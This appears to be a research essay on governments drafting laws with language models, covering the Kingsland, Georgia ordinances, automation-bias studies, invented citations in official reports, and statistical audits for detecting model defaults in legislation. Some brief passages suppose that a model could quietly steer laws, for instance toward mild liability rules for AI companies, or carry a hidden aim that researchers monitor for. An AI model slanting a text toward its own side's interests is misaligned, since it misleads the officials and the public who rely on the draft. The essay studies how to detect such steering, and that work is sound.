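The researchers also looked for selective acceptance, in which people follow advice more readily when it fits what they already believe. In the second experiment, 904 members of the public were more likely to follow a prediction that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that they were on guard after a recent scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly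 accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. If so, officials can resist a bias that has been in the news for months. But no scandal has alerted reviewers to repair deadlines, and a reviewer has no reason to question a default that matches what she already assumes.

### Professionals who review model drafts

Some American clinics use language models to draft replies to patients' messages, so doctors have had to review model drafts in large numbers earlier than most professions. *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025) reports a study in which 20 practising doctors worked through 18 messages in a simulated inbox. Four of the drafted replies contained planted errors. Each error got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor addressed all four. Between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts were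 sent unedited.

Training doctors to use AI doesn't seem to be enough for them to catch its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a test of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of instruction in using AI. One group saw correct advice from a model on all six practice cases, and the other saw advice with deliberate errors on three of them. Diagnostic scores averaged about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second.

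No trial of this kind seems to have tested government lawyers or legislative staff. Like the doctors, they probably have too much to read and know their subject well. But the planted errors were medically wrong, and a doctor who noticed one would have known what to do. A default such as a 30-day deadline isn't wrong in that sense, so reviewers will probably notice it less often than the doctors noticed errors, unless it affects someone who complains.

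### Rules that require a human check

Governments often respond to these worries by requiring a person to review the machine's output, as the US Department of Transportation's AI policy does. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that they rely on people to spot a system's mistakes and overrule it, which most of the evidence suggests people can't do reliably. The requirement then does harm, because it reassures the public about a tool that the agency would otherwise have to justify, and it shifts the blame for failures to the reviewer. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt the tool, and to submit that evidence to public review.

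Much of the research behind Green's argument concerns predictions, such as a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A judge who sees only a score has little basis for overruling it. A reviewer can read every word of a draft law, so the argument is probably weaker as a claim that reviewers will accept errors in the text, but it seems just as strong as a claim that they will miss options the draft omits.

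U.S. House guidance forbids staff to use AI to finalize legislation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. A model may help write a bill, but a person has to work on it last, and presumably even a minor correction, such as fixing a comma, would meet that requirement. Most of the staff who spoke to the reporters said they didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case in which the House or Senate had disciplined anyone for breaking them. Many state legislatures have no rules on AI.

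### Kingsland, Georgia

Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people, often does work that a larger city would give to a lawyer or grant writer. In response to a records request, he released the history of his free ChatGPT account, which covers 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) compares these sessions with the laws Kingsland later passed.

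In December 2025 Spell heard talk of a data centre coming to the city, which had no building standards for one. He pasted rules proposed by another Georgia county, DeKalb, into ChatGPT and typed, "Rewrite this as a new ordinance for the City of Kingsland, Georgia." The draft took less than a minute. Guillaud (2026), in *Vers des municipalités pilotées à l'IA*, adds that Spell accepted the model's suggestions within minutes and used its wording in the ordinance without adding any of his own. ChatGPT wrote or edited most of the text, including the standards for water and noise.

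The council passed the ordinance on 9 March 2026 by three votes to none, with one member absent. Before the vote, a member called it really good work and said they didn't know who had put it together.

Other texts went through with even less attention. In October 2025 Spell asked for an ordinance on backflow, which is when dirty water flows the wrong way through pipes. ChatGPT offered to turn its first draft into a full ordinance, then to add a resolution setting fees, then to write a guide for staff and customers. Spell replied "yes" each time, and the session took about three minutes. The city approved the package almost unchanged two weeks later, according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026). *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the one-line request that began a policy under Title VI, the federal law against discrimination in programmes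 that receive federal money. The policy passed four days later with only the contact details changed, according to AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026).

The backflow session also shows a default that a study of clauses would miss. From April 2025, ChatGPT ended more than half of its answers to Spell by proposing a specific next step. He had not asked for a fee resolution, so ChatGPT's tendency to offer more work influenced which legal documents the city adopted, as well as what they contained.

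Spell told Transformer's reporter that AI is not running the city and that a human reviews every ordinance. He also said that if ChatGPT produces something that meets the city's needs without editing, the city uses it. The two claims are consistent, since a careful reader can decide that a text needs no changes, but several faults got through that a fairly quick check would have caught.

| Fault | Kind of error | What could have caught it |
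|---|---|---|
| The data centre ordinance refers to a "heavy industrial" zone, which Kingsland doesn't have | Acceptance | Comparing the draft with the city's own zoning code |
| The backflow package charges a $25 registration fee every year instead of once | Acceptance | Asking the water superintendent |
| The city held no public hearing on the data centre ordinance | Omission | Checking the state's procedure for zoning decisions |

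In *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*, Downing (2026) reports that the water superintendent, when asked, recognised the annual fee as a mistake and didn't recognise another fee at all. The city employed someone who could have corrected the package, but it is unclear whether the superintendent saw it before the vote. Spell couldn't explain some of the terms in another resolution the council had adopted, and suggested that the reporter ask ChatGPT where they came from.

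If the manager, one colleague and the three council members had each had an independent 30% chance (an invented figure) of noticing the nonexistent zone, there would have been about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) that all five missed it. But their chances were probably not independent, because the council could assume that the manager had checked the draft, and the manager could assume that a text based on another county's rules was basically sound. The reviewers were not greatly rushed, since eleven weeks passed between the first draft and the vote.

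People outside the city government eventually reviewed the ordinance. Eleven days after the vote, a businessman applied to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centres. Spell learned about the missing hearing in April, at a meeting with Emily Floore of St. Marys Riverkeeper, a local environmental group. Later that day, while drafting an email to her, he asked ChatGPT to reword something so that it wouldn't sound as if the city had broken the law. He maintains that the ordinance may not have needed a hearing. The city then apologised for what it called an "unintentional procedural oversight" and proposed to suspend the ordinance for 90 days (News4Jax, *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules*, 2026). The council later rescinded it.

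None of this shows a slant. The "heavy industrial" zone may simply be left over from DeKalb's text, and a person copying that text by hand could have made the same mistake. The ordinance's provisions also don't consistently favour one side. It generally kept large data centres 500 feet from residential zones, which developers would dislike, but it let the city manager waive a rule requiring the centres to cool their equipment with recirculated water. It is unclear whether the waiver power came from DeKalb or from ChatGPT, and Spell made the request only once, so nobody can tell what the model would usually have written. The case is good evidence that review can be thin enough to let a default through, because a mistaken fee reached Kingsland's code and a slanted clause could have done so just as easily.

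Kingsland may be worse than most places, or only more open. Mila Gascó-Hernández, who studies local governments' use of AI at the University at Albany, told Transformer that she sees public employees use AI output without reading it or adapting it to local conditions. WSB-TV's *Use of AI in legislation puts county commission at odds* (2026) reports that two commissioners in Fulton County, also in Georgia, argued about the use of AI before a meeting in September 2026, with the vote still to come, after one of them said that AI tools had written all or part of some agenda items.

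### Invented citations as a rough indicator

Very few governments will release their chatbot sessions, so outsiders need some other sign of how carefully officials review AI-drafted text. One possible sign is citations to studies that don't exist, which language models sometimes invent. A reviewer can usually catch one by searching for its title, even without knowing the subject.

In May 2025 a US presidential commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on children's health with about 500 footnotes. *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist* (Kennard and Manto, 2025), an article by reporters at the news site NOTUS, found that seven of the sources did not appear to exist. One listed author told the reporters that she had not written the paper attributed to her. Other reporters found traces of OpenAI's software in some of the report's web links. The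 White House blamed formatting problems and issued a corrected version.

The seven missing studies are stronger evidence that nobody checked every footnote in the report than that nobody checked any. With seven false footnotes among 500, someone who looked up 20 at random would have had only about a one-in-four chance of finding at least one. They would have had to look up around 50 to have an even chance.

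An Australian case is harder to excuse because a brief check could have exposed the problem. The country's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations, and published the report in 2025. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte refunded part of the fee and disclosed that it had used a language model. Orland (2025), in *Deloitte will refund Australian government for AI hallucination-filled report*, notes that the corrected version lists 127 of the original 141 sources. If all 14 deleted sources were false, looking up ten of the 141 at random would have had about a two-in-three chance of exposing at least one. The consultancy and the department could each have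 done this before publication.

Congress has produced a cruder example. In the summer of 2026, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna filed an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary that began with a fragment of a chatbot session, including the time and the words "Claude responded". Anyone who read the first line could have seen it. Luna said that her staff had not used AI to write the amendment itself, so the slip is evidence only about how the summary was reviewed.

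Invented citations have a selection problem as an indicator, because they are discovered only in documents that an outsider later checks. A reviewer might also concentrate on the recommendations and leave the references to others. Still, checking that a source exists is much easier than asking whether the burden of proof should fall on the host. An office that failed at the easier task probably didn't do the harder one systematically either.

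### The House drafting office

In the US House of Representatives, the Office of the Legislative Counsel employs nonpartisan lawyers who specialise in drafting. They review many of the AI-written bills that staff and outside groups now produce.

Reviewers have a lot to read. Burke (2025), in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, reported that his office prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments in the Congress of 2023–24, most of which were never introduced or adopted. For the 68 attorneys it had in 2024, that is about 380 texts each a year, or one and a half every working day. By April 2025 the office had 73 attorneys, up from 47 in 2018, but their average experience had fallen from 15.5 years to 12.1. The share with less than ten years of service rose from 40% to 56% over the same period. The experienced attorneys also have to train the new ones, which leaves them less time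 for drafting.

It is less clear how much AI has added. Politico's story about AI drafts swamping the office cited a 72% rise in requests, but that figure covers only the first 60 days of the Congress that began in January 2025. The Next Web points out that the office received 23,239 requests over the first 13 months, up 5.7% from 21,979 in the same part of the previous Congress. The number of attorneys, which had reached 78, grew faster.

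Any extra strain must therefore come mostly from the time each request takes. An anonymous adviser told Politico that the office spends longer repairing AI-drafted legislation than it would writing it from scratch. The office has been more cautious. Burke testified in March 2026 that he expected AI to increase the workload in the near term, and that outside text often takes significantly longer to review and revise, whether a person or a computer wrote it. He declined to comment for Politico's article.

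People familiar with the office describe quite technical faults, such as wrong references to existing statutes, or a bill that defines "state" as the 50 states, which can shut Washington DC and tribal nations out of a federal programme. Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, said that AI struggles to tell whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, deduction, exclusion or grant.

Some of these faults change what a law is for. A $1,000 deduction saves a taxpayer in the 37% federal bracket $370 and one in the 12% bracket $120, whereas a $1,000 credit saves each of them $1,000 if they owe that much. If a member wanted to help poorer families and got a deduction, the bill would have the wrong objective, but a good drafting lawyer would probably notice. The House office does much more to catch such faults than Kingsland's council did. Politico knew of no wholly AI-written bill that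 had reached a vote by August 2026, though any number of bills with a few AI-written clauses could have.

The Congressional Research Service, which summarizes bills, tested models on this task and found that only about 3% of their summaries met its standards, according to Govly's *The Congressional Research Service and the Future of AI-Enabled Policy Analysis* (2026). The test measured the quality of the summaries, but it suggests that specialists with a written standard and enough time are hard to satisfy.

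### Checking form and questioning policy

The House lawyers' job is to express members' policies clearly and faithfully. They can tell a staffer that a deduction won't do what her boss announced, but they can't easily tell her that a $250 fine is too low or that a bill should tax overnight stays, because a nonpartisan office that did so would soon lose the trust of half the House. Porto Alegre's lawyers kept to a similar limit when they left the merits of ChatGPT's water-meter bill to the elected members.

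But a lawyer can ask whether anyone chose a policy without having a view on it. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* describes how Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, worked. Members first discussed a proposal in general terms. Hussey then grilled committee staff about their policy choices, the consequences and the alternatives before he and a colleague wrote the text. The House tax committee ended the purely conceptual discussions in the mid-1990s, when it began to require legislative language before members debated a bill. Outside groups were also supplying more of the text, so this decline started long before ChatGPT.

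An AI draft arrives with all of Hussey's questions already answered. If the lawyer asks the staffer whether she meant the exemption to last five years, she may say yes because five years is in the draft and sounds reasonable. She may also know less about the subject than if she had written the draft herself. *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* (Moon, 2026) relays the concern that staff who draft with AI don't have to learn the subject as thoroughly.

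The lawyer may not get to ask, because by April 2025 the House's drafting office had introduced a "formatting only" track, in which staff who already have a text can have it put into the proper layout without legal review. Burke presented this as a way to save the lawyers' time for clients who want their advice, which is sensible, since the office can't review everything closely. But a complete AI draft can also go through the office this way without a lawyer considering what it does. Burke gave no figure for how many bills take this route.

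TaxProf Blog describes a more hopeful possibility, in which staff use a model repeatedly while they work out a policy with the expert drafters, instead of using it once to produce a finished bill. Something like Hussey's questioning could then return. But the lawyers would have to meet with staff before the text is settled, and Burke told the House that the workload already leaves them too little time for that.

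## What it would take to notice steering

Steering can only show up as a pattern across many drafts. Even a reviewer who questioned every clause, as Ward Hussey did, could not tell from the seaside clerk's ordinance whether the model had steered it. Suppose the draft makes the town prove that a flat is not the host's main home. Many careful people would write the same clause, and the clerk could give good reasons for it. The same is true of her other seven choices.

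A single draft is weak evidence that a model leans one way. Suppose the town's lawyer thinks there is an even chance that the model leans towards hosts. A model with no lean would put the burden of proof on the town in 50% of its drafts, and a model with a mild lean would do so in 55%. After reading one draft that puts the burden on the town, the lawyer should raise her estimate that the model leans towards hosts from 50% to only 52% (0.55 divided by 1.05).

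### How many drafts it takes

Researchers who wanted better evidence could compare a group of drafts written with the model to a group written without it, and count how many in each put the burden on the town. The two shares will differ somewhat by chance. By convention, researchers treat a difference as real if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. They also usually want an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does exist, which statisticians call 80% power. If the true shares are p₁ and p₂, each group then needs about this many drafts:

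n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from 80% power. For a rise from 50% to 55%, this gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 drafts in each group.

| Share with the model (50% without it) | Drafts needed in each group | Human drafts needed if model drafts are unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1,560 | 785 |
| 60% | 385 | 196 |
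| 70% | 90 | 49 |
| 90% | 17 | 12 |

The last column matters because a model, unlike people, can write thousands of drafts overnight. But even unlimited model drafts only halve the number of human drafts needed to detect a small shift.

No single government makes enough law to detect steering this way. A town that passed 20 ordinances a year, each with a burden-of-proof clause, would take 78 years to produce 1,560 of them, and both assumptions are generous. A ministry that made 100 regulations a year would take almost 16 years, and its supplier would have replaced the model many times by then.

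A strong default is much easier to detect. If a model turned an even split among human drafters into 90% for one side, 17 drafts in each group would usually be enough. For mild leans, researchers might do better by looking at many terms together. If they recorded which side each of the eight choices in an ordinance favours, 195 ordinances would supply 1,560 choices. But the choices in one ordinance tend to favour the same side, since a draft that aims to protect housing will probably be strict throughout. With a correlation of 0.2 between choices, the researchers would need about 470 ordinances instead. They would also miss any shifts that cancel out, such as higher fines combined with wider exemptions.

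Testing the eight choices separately avoids that problem, but at the 5% level, eight independent tests have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Keeping the overall risk at 5% requires a stricter threshold, which raises the number of drafts needed from 1,560 to about 2,540.

### Pooling laws from many places

One ordinance from each of 1,560 towns that used the model and 1,560 that didn't would be a large enough sample if the drafts were independent, as the formula assumes. But towns copy each other. Kingsland's data centre ordinance, for example, began as another county's proposed rules. If the ordinances come in clusters of 20 that share a source, and the correlation within a cluster is 0.1, the researchers need 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many, or about 4,500 in each group. With a correlation of 0.5, they need about 16,400.

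If a thousand towns draft ordinances with the same release of ChatGPT, the ordinances are good evidence about that release, but they are only one case for judging whether language models in general shift the law. Adding more models, rather than more towns, helps answer the general question, though less than one would hope, because models from different companies resemble each other.

Towns also decide whether to use a model. Those without a lawyer may be more eager to use one, and they would probably write different laws anyway. Someone comparing enacted laws could easily mistake that difference for an effect of the model, which is a good reason to test the models directly.

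### An audit, step by step

To start the test, researchers might write 30 briefs on ordinary subjects such as heating repairs and holiday lets, each with a goal and a few facts about the town. They would list in advance the choices each brief leaves open and which side each answer favours, so that they couldn't go looking for a slant afterwards. Because every drafter gets the same brief, differences between the drafts must come from the drafter or from chance. Researchers' briefs are likely to be tidier than the one-line requests that officials type, but the chat logs that some cities have released would supply more realistic ones.

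Each brief then goes to several models in several wordings, for example four models and five wordings with 20 runs of each, so 30 briefs produce 12,000 drafts. If a 30-day deadline turns up under all five wordings, it is probably a default rather than a reaction to one phrase. Each model produces only 100 drafts per brief, which is enough to detect a shift of 20 percentage points on a single clause but far too few to detect a shift of five. The results would also apply only to the releases tested. A commercial drafting tool adds its own system prompt, so an audit of Claude or Gemini would not show how a product built on either model behaves.

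Human drafts serve as the control, and they are the expensive part. At one working day each, 785 drafts would take a lawyer about three and a half years. The researchers would also have to make sure that none of the lawyers used a chatbot. Laws from before late 2022 are a cheaper control, and hardly anyone was drafting with a language model then. But nobody wrote those laws to these briefs, and views on holiday lets have changed since.

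Next, people code the clauses without knowing who wrote them. They record the number of days, who has to prove what, and whom each exemption helps. Two of them code the same sample to check that they agree. Hiding the source may be easier than it sounds. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, cite several studies in which people identified machine-written text with 50% to 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Atkinson and O'Bryan cite another study in which people who often write with ChatGPT could identify such text reliably, so lawyers who use a chatbot every day would make poor coders because they could recognize the source.

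If each of the 12,000 drafts contains eight choices, the researchers would have 96,000 to code and would be tempted to have a model do it. Random mistakes would only make the audit less sensitive. If the grader miscoded one clause in ten in either direction, a shift of five points would look like four, and the audit would need about 2,450 drafts instead of 1,560. Lopsided mistakes are worse. If the grader coded every model-written clause correctly but miscoded a tenth of the human clauses that put the burden on the town, it would find a gap of five points where none exists. A grader may also share the default being tested and treat it as normal. It seems safer to have a model extract facts, such as a deadline in days, and have people judge whom a clause favours. The researchers would still have to check a sample of the model's work on both human and model-written drafts.

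Finally, they compare the results issue by issue. If the model puts the burden on the town 20 percentage points more often than the lawyers did, its default differs from human practice. That doesn't show the model does it too often, because nobody has agreed on a neutral baseline and the lawyers may have a lean too. Existing statutes, opinion polls and an even split would each give a different baseline.

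Some comparisons need less agreement about what is neutral. If two models given the same briefs differ by 20 points, at least one must depart from any given standard of neutrality. To look for a bias towards AI companies, researchers could ask for liability rules for several industries with similar risks and see whether the AI industry gets the mildest rules. People could reasonably disagree about which industries are similar, but they could do so in public. Even a perfect audit would cover only the first two of the four links, since it would not test whether a default survives review.

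Researchers can also examine the model instead of its drafts. They can study the numbers it computes while it writes, try to translate them into words, and look for signs of an aim that nobody gave it. In late 2026 these methods are useful enough for developers to use in monitoring models, but not reliable enough to be the main safeguard, because a method that finds nothing may have missed something. Most of them also require access to the model's internals, which a town doesn't have. A default picked up from training data may also involve no hidden aim for researchers to find.

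### Finding out that a model was used

To study real laws instead of test drafts, researchers would first have to know which ones a model helped write. If 30% of the supposedly human laws had come from the model, a five-point shift would look like 3.5 points, and detecting it would take about 3,190 laws in each group. Such mistakes are likely. More than 40% of American public employees used AI tools for work in 2025, up from 28% in the second quarter of 2024, according to a Gallup finding cited by Transformer.

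One way to look for steering is to request the chatbot sessions behind laws. In the autumn of 2026, Transformer's reporter filed more than 150 public records requests for such sessions with more than 120 local governments. Some refused, citing legal privilege, and many were still searching when the article came out in late November. A handful sent screenshots of a few sessions, and only Kingsland's city manager sent a complete history. The officials who sent nothing may draft quite differently from those who responded.

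Earlier requests in Washington State had produced more. Sanford (2025), in *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*, describes asking nearly a dozen cities for two years of ChatGPT logs and getting thousands of pages. Bellingham and Everett answered fastest and most fully, with logs from nearly every department but none from elected officials. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, said she had used ChatGPT and Claude for work without logging in, so nothing was saved. She considered the work "transitory", a category of record that officials need not keep for long. She said she now makes sure to log in.

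The law on records of prompts and answers is unsettled. In North Carolina, they count as public records if they concern public business, according to Coates' Canons' *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* (2026). But an office may destroy many drafts and working papers once it has approved the final version, if it no longer needs them to support that version. The agency may also have trouble exporting records from an employee's free chatbot account. Florida League of Cities' *Top Legal Issues Checklist* (2026) similarly advises cities to keep working drafts until the final version is out, though they must keep any output that supports a decision for longer. Choi's *Public Records Act Meets AI* (2026) explains that, as of April 2026, it was still an open question in California whether the public can demand prompts and outputs at all.

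An auditor would most want to see the official's request and the model's first answer, but these are the records an office is most likely to treat as disposable. Under the US Department of Transportation's seven-day retention limit, they will usually be gone before the department publishes a proposed rule.

### Traces in the published text

Another way is to look for signs of model-written text in what governments publish. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* estimates the share of text in a collection that came from models, without classifying individual documents. In 15,919 United Nations press releases, the estimated share rose from 3.1% in the first quarter of 2023 to 10.1% in the third, then more slowly to 13.7% by the third quarter of 2024. The method also finds about 1.5% to 3% in some other collections from before ChatGPT, so the 3.1% may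 be mostly noise. The slowdown may mean that adoption had levelled off, or that newer models had become harder to detect.

Suvanto and colleagues studied texts closer to lawmaking. They trained a simple classifier on British and Swedish parliamentary texts from before ChatGPT and on versions that language models had written from summaries of those texts. The classifier adds up a weight for each word and pair of words, so anyone can see why it flagged a text. For example, writing "United Kingdom" instead of "UK" slightly raises a text's score for machine authorship. They then applied the classifier to 4,209 British written statements and 13,565 Swedish motions, which are proposals from members of parliament.

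| | Flagged as a whole | At least one paragraph flagged |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| UK, 2026 (to April) | 2.1% | 15.5% |
| Sweden, 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| Sweden, 2025–26 (to April) | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The earliest rows give the false-positive rate, since they predate ChatGPT. If that rate has stayed the same, about 13% of the British statements in 2026 contained a model-written paragraph. But the rate may have changed, because the British paragraph figure had already risen to 3.5% in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November. Some of the later increase could come from changes in subject or style, but hardly all of it.

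Both studies cover texts that create no duties or penalties. Atkinson and O'Bryan found no sign of AI in the Federal Register documents they sampled. They warn that a change in detector scores alone doesn't justify strong conclusions, and suggest using the scores to choose which offices to investigate by other means, such as interviews and procurement records. The company that makes their detector helped fund the study, though that seems unlikely to have led to a finding of no AI use.

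All AI-text detectors have a more basic limitation for noticing steering, because they measure a draft's wording and not the policy choices that a model's defaults can influence. If an official rewrites ChatGPT's ordinance in her own style, she will remove most of the traces a detector looks for but may leave every deadline and exemption unchanged. If she instead decides everything herself and has a model polish the sentences, the detector could well flag the draft.

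### What officials have to disclose

Researchers wouldn't need detectors if governments disclosed when they used a model, but few are required to. Bar-Siman-Tov reports that in the Inter-Parliamentary Union's 2024 survey, only 7% of parliaments had comprehensive rules on AI, 11% had at least some legal rules, and 14% had internal procedures. In nonbinding guidelines, the Union asks parliaments to label AI-assisted documents with the tool and its version, which is the information an auditor would need. Suvanto and colleagues searched their texts for the names of popular models and related terms and found no disclosures.

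Written guidance has not helped much in American cities either. In July 2024 Everett told its staff to label any AI-generated material released to the public for policy decisions. None of the records Sanford reviewed carried a label. One was a letter, written entirely by ChatGPT from a three-sentence prompt, in which the mayor asked a congressman to co-sponsor a bill on police drones. Everett's communications manager asked where the line falls between text that AI generated and text it assisted with, and many of the documents are a mixture. According to The Next Web, a congressional staff member told Politico that people who use AI tend not to talk about it because it still feels taboo.

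A bill introduced in New York in September 2026 would make state lawmakers disclose their use of AI. Fanning (2026), in *Did AI write that speech?*, reports that "countless" members already use it to draft floor speeches.

American federal agencies must publish inventories of their uses of AI. As Atkinson and O'Bryan point out, the requirement exempts the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, and auditors have found some inventories incomplete or inaccurate. An entry such as the Department of Transportation's "AI-assisted rulemaking" also doesn't identify any particular rule. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, quotes a suggestion by the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, that agencies "might prioritize transparency", but the Conference doesn't require them to.

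Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required anyone who publishes AI-generated text on matters of public interest, including politics and public administration, to label it unless a person has reviewed it or exercised editorial control, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* sets out. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, a cursory check isn't enough for the exception, and any material change by AI after sign-off cancels it. This should discourage officials from publishing machine text unread. But a draft law normally goes through human review, so even a ministry that took the rule seriously would rarely have to label one, including when its reviewers had read and accepted the model's defaults.

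### Which remedies have evidence behind them

No published experiment seems to have tested any remedy on people who draft laws. Some remedies have been tested on other tasks, and others have only been proposed.

| Remedy | Nearest evidence | Status in lawmaking |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Warnings to writers, which didn't work | Mostly voluntary and rarely followed |
| Kept transcripts | Individual cases | Patchy, under records laws |
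| Requests for alternatives | Instructions to summarising models, with mixed results | Proposed |
| A second model | Studies of how similar models are | Proposed |
| CRAFT principles | None | Proposed |
| A human outline first | A budget experiment, with limited protection | Proposed |

Disclosure would make research possible by sorting laws into groups that researchers could compare. It would probably help readers of the draft less, because they still wouldn't know which clauses to question. A list of the terms the clerk hadn't asked for would be much more useful to the council, but no government seems to require one.

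Transcripts have been more useful, at least for finding things out afterwards. Coates' Canons describes a ChatGPT log from Washington in which a city employee, preparing to buy billing software, asked for contract requirements that would exclude one supplier "without explicitly saying so", and then for others that would favour a competitor. Some of the wording reached the final document, and the competitor won a contract worth $2.7 million. The favouritism was deliberate rather than a model default, but anyone who read only the requirements would have had trouble telling the difference.

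A transcript also lets an auditor resend the request a hundred times to see whether the disputed term keeps appearing, if someone recorded the model's version and the supplier still offers it. The main risk is that officials who know their chats are public will stop logging in.

*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* proposes showing the prompts to the people who review a draft, so that they can use the transcript before the vote. It also advises agencies to ask a model for counterarguments and competing views, and to ask the same question more than once. These suggestions are sensible, but Ascher offers them as provisional and reports no test of them. The closest evidence comes from work on summaries, where telling models to treat speakers equally did not make the summaries fairer, but summarising in stages helped.

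Ascher adds that agreement between several answers should give more confidence in the result. That is reasonable for a question with a right answer, such as whether a rule fits a court's decision, but it can mislead on an open policy choice. If a model puts the burden of proof on the town in nine drafts out of ten, three drafts in a row will all do so 73% of the time, and the clerk would mistake the model's strong default for settled law.

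A second model has the same weakness if it shares the first one's defaults. If each puts the burden on the town in 90% of its drafts, their drafts will differ on this point in only 18% of cases. If the second model splits evenly, they will differ half the time. So a second model is most useful on points where models differ, and a clerk can't know in advance which those are. Asking the second model to list every choice the first made without instructions might work better, since it could list choices it would also have made, but nobody appears to have tried this systematically.

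The CRAFT principles (control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency) are the broadest proposal. Fourie and colleagues want policymakers to decide what a model is for and stay able to work without it, check its output against original sources, name a person who answers for each decision, look for groups and ideas the model has left out, and disclose its role. They want fuller disclosure when the model contributed to the substance of a policy than when it only tidied the language. They disclose that a model wrote the first draft of their own table of principles, but a reader still can't tell whether any item in the table was the model's idea.

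The fairness principle is the most relevant to omitted options because it directs officials to sources beyond the model. But like most of the others, it takes time, and officials often use a model because they are short of time. Ascher therefore recommends that an agency produce no more machine text than its staff can properly check, and that it not use a model where checking would take as long as doing the work. In Everett, for example, ChatGPT sorted 29 public comments on the city's development plan into a "high growth" category and described them as worried about rapid development. An employee looked through the comments, found that their overall tone favoured more housing, and objected, but nobody could check 50,000 comments that way in an afternoon.

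Writing an outline before opening the chatbot takes little effort, and some evidence supports it. The experiment with city budgets suggests that an outline would not fully protect the clerk's opinions, but it could better protect the text. Models mostly follow explicit instructions, so if the clerk has decided on the deadline, the burden of proof and the penalty beforehand, the model has less to fill in. She can only decide the questions she thinks of, but she could first ask the model which questions she needs to decide. An Everett employee did something similar, uploading a draft ordinance on tenant protections and asking ChatGPT which policy questions the city should consider.

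An outline also helps the reviewer. If the clerk files it with the draft, the town's lawyer can compare the two and mark every term that appears only in the draft. She would then have a short list of decisions that nobody in the town had made yet, which she could read to the council before the vote. The list would not tell her whether the model's drafts lean consistently in one direction, because establishing that would take drafts from hundreds of towns.
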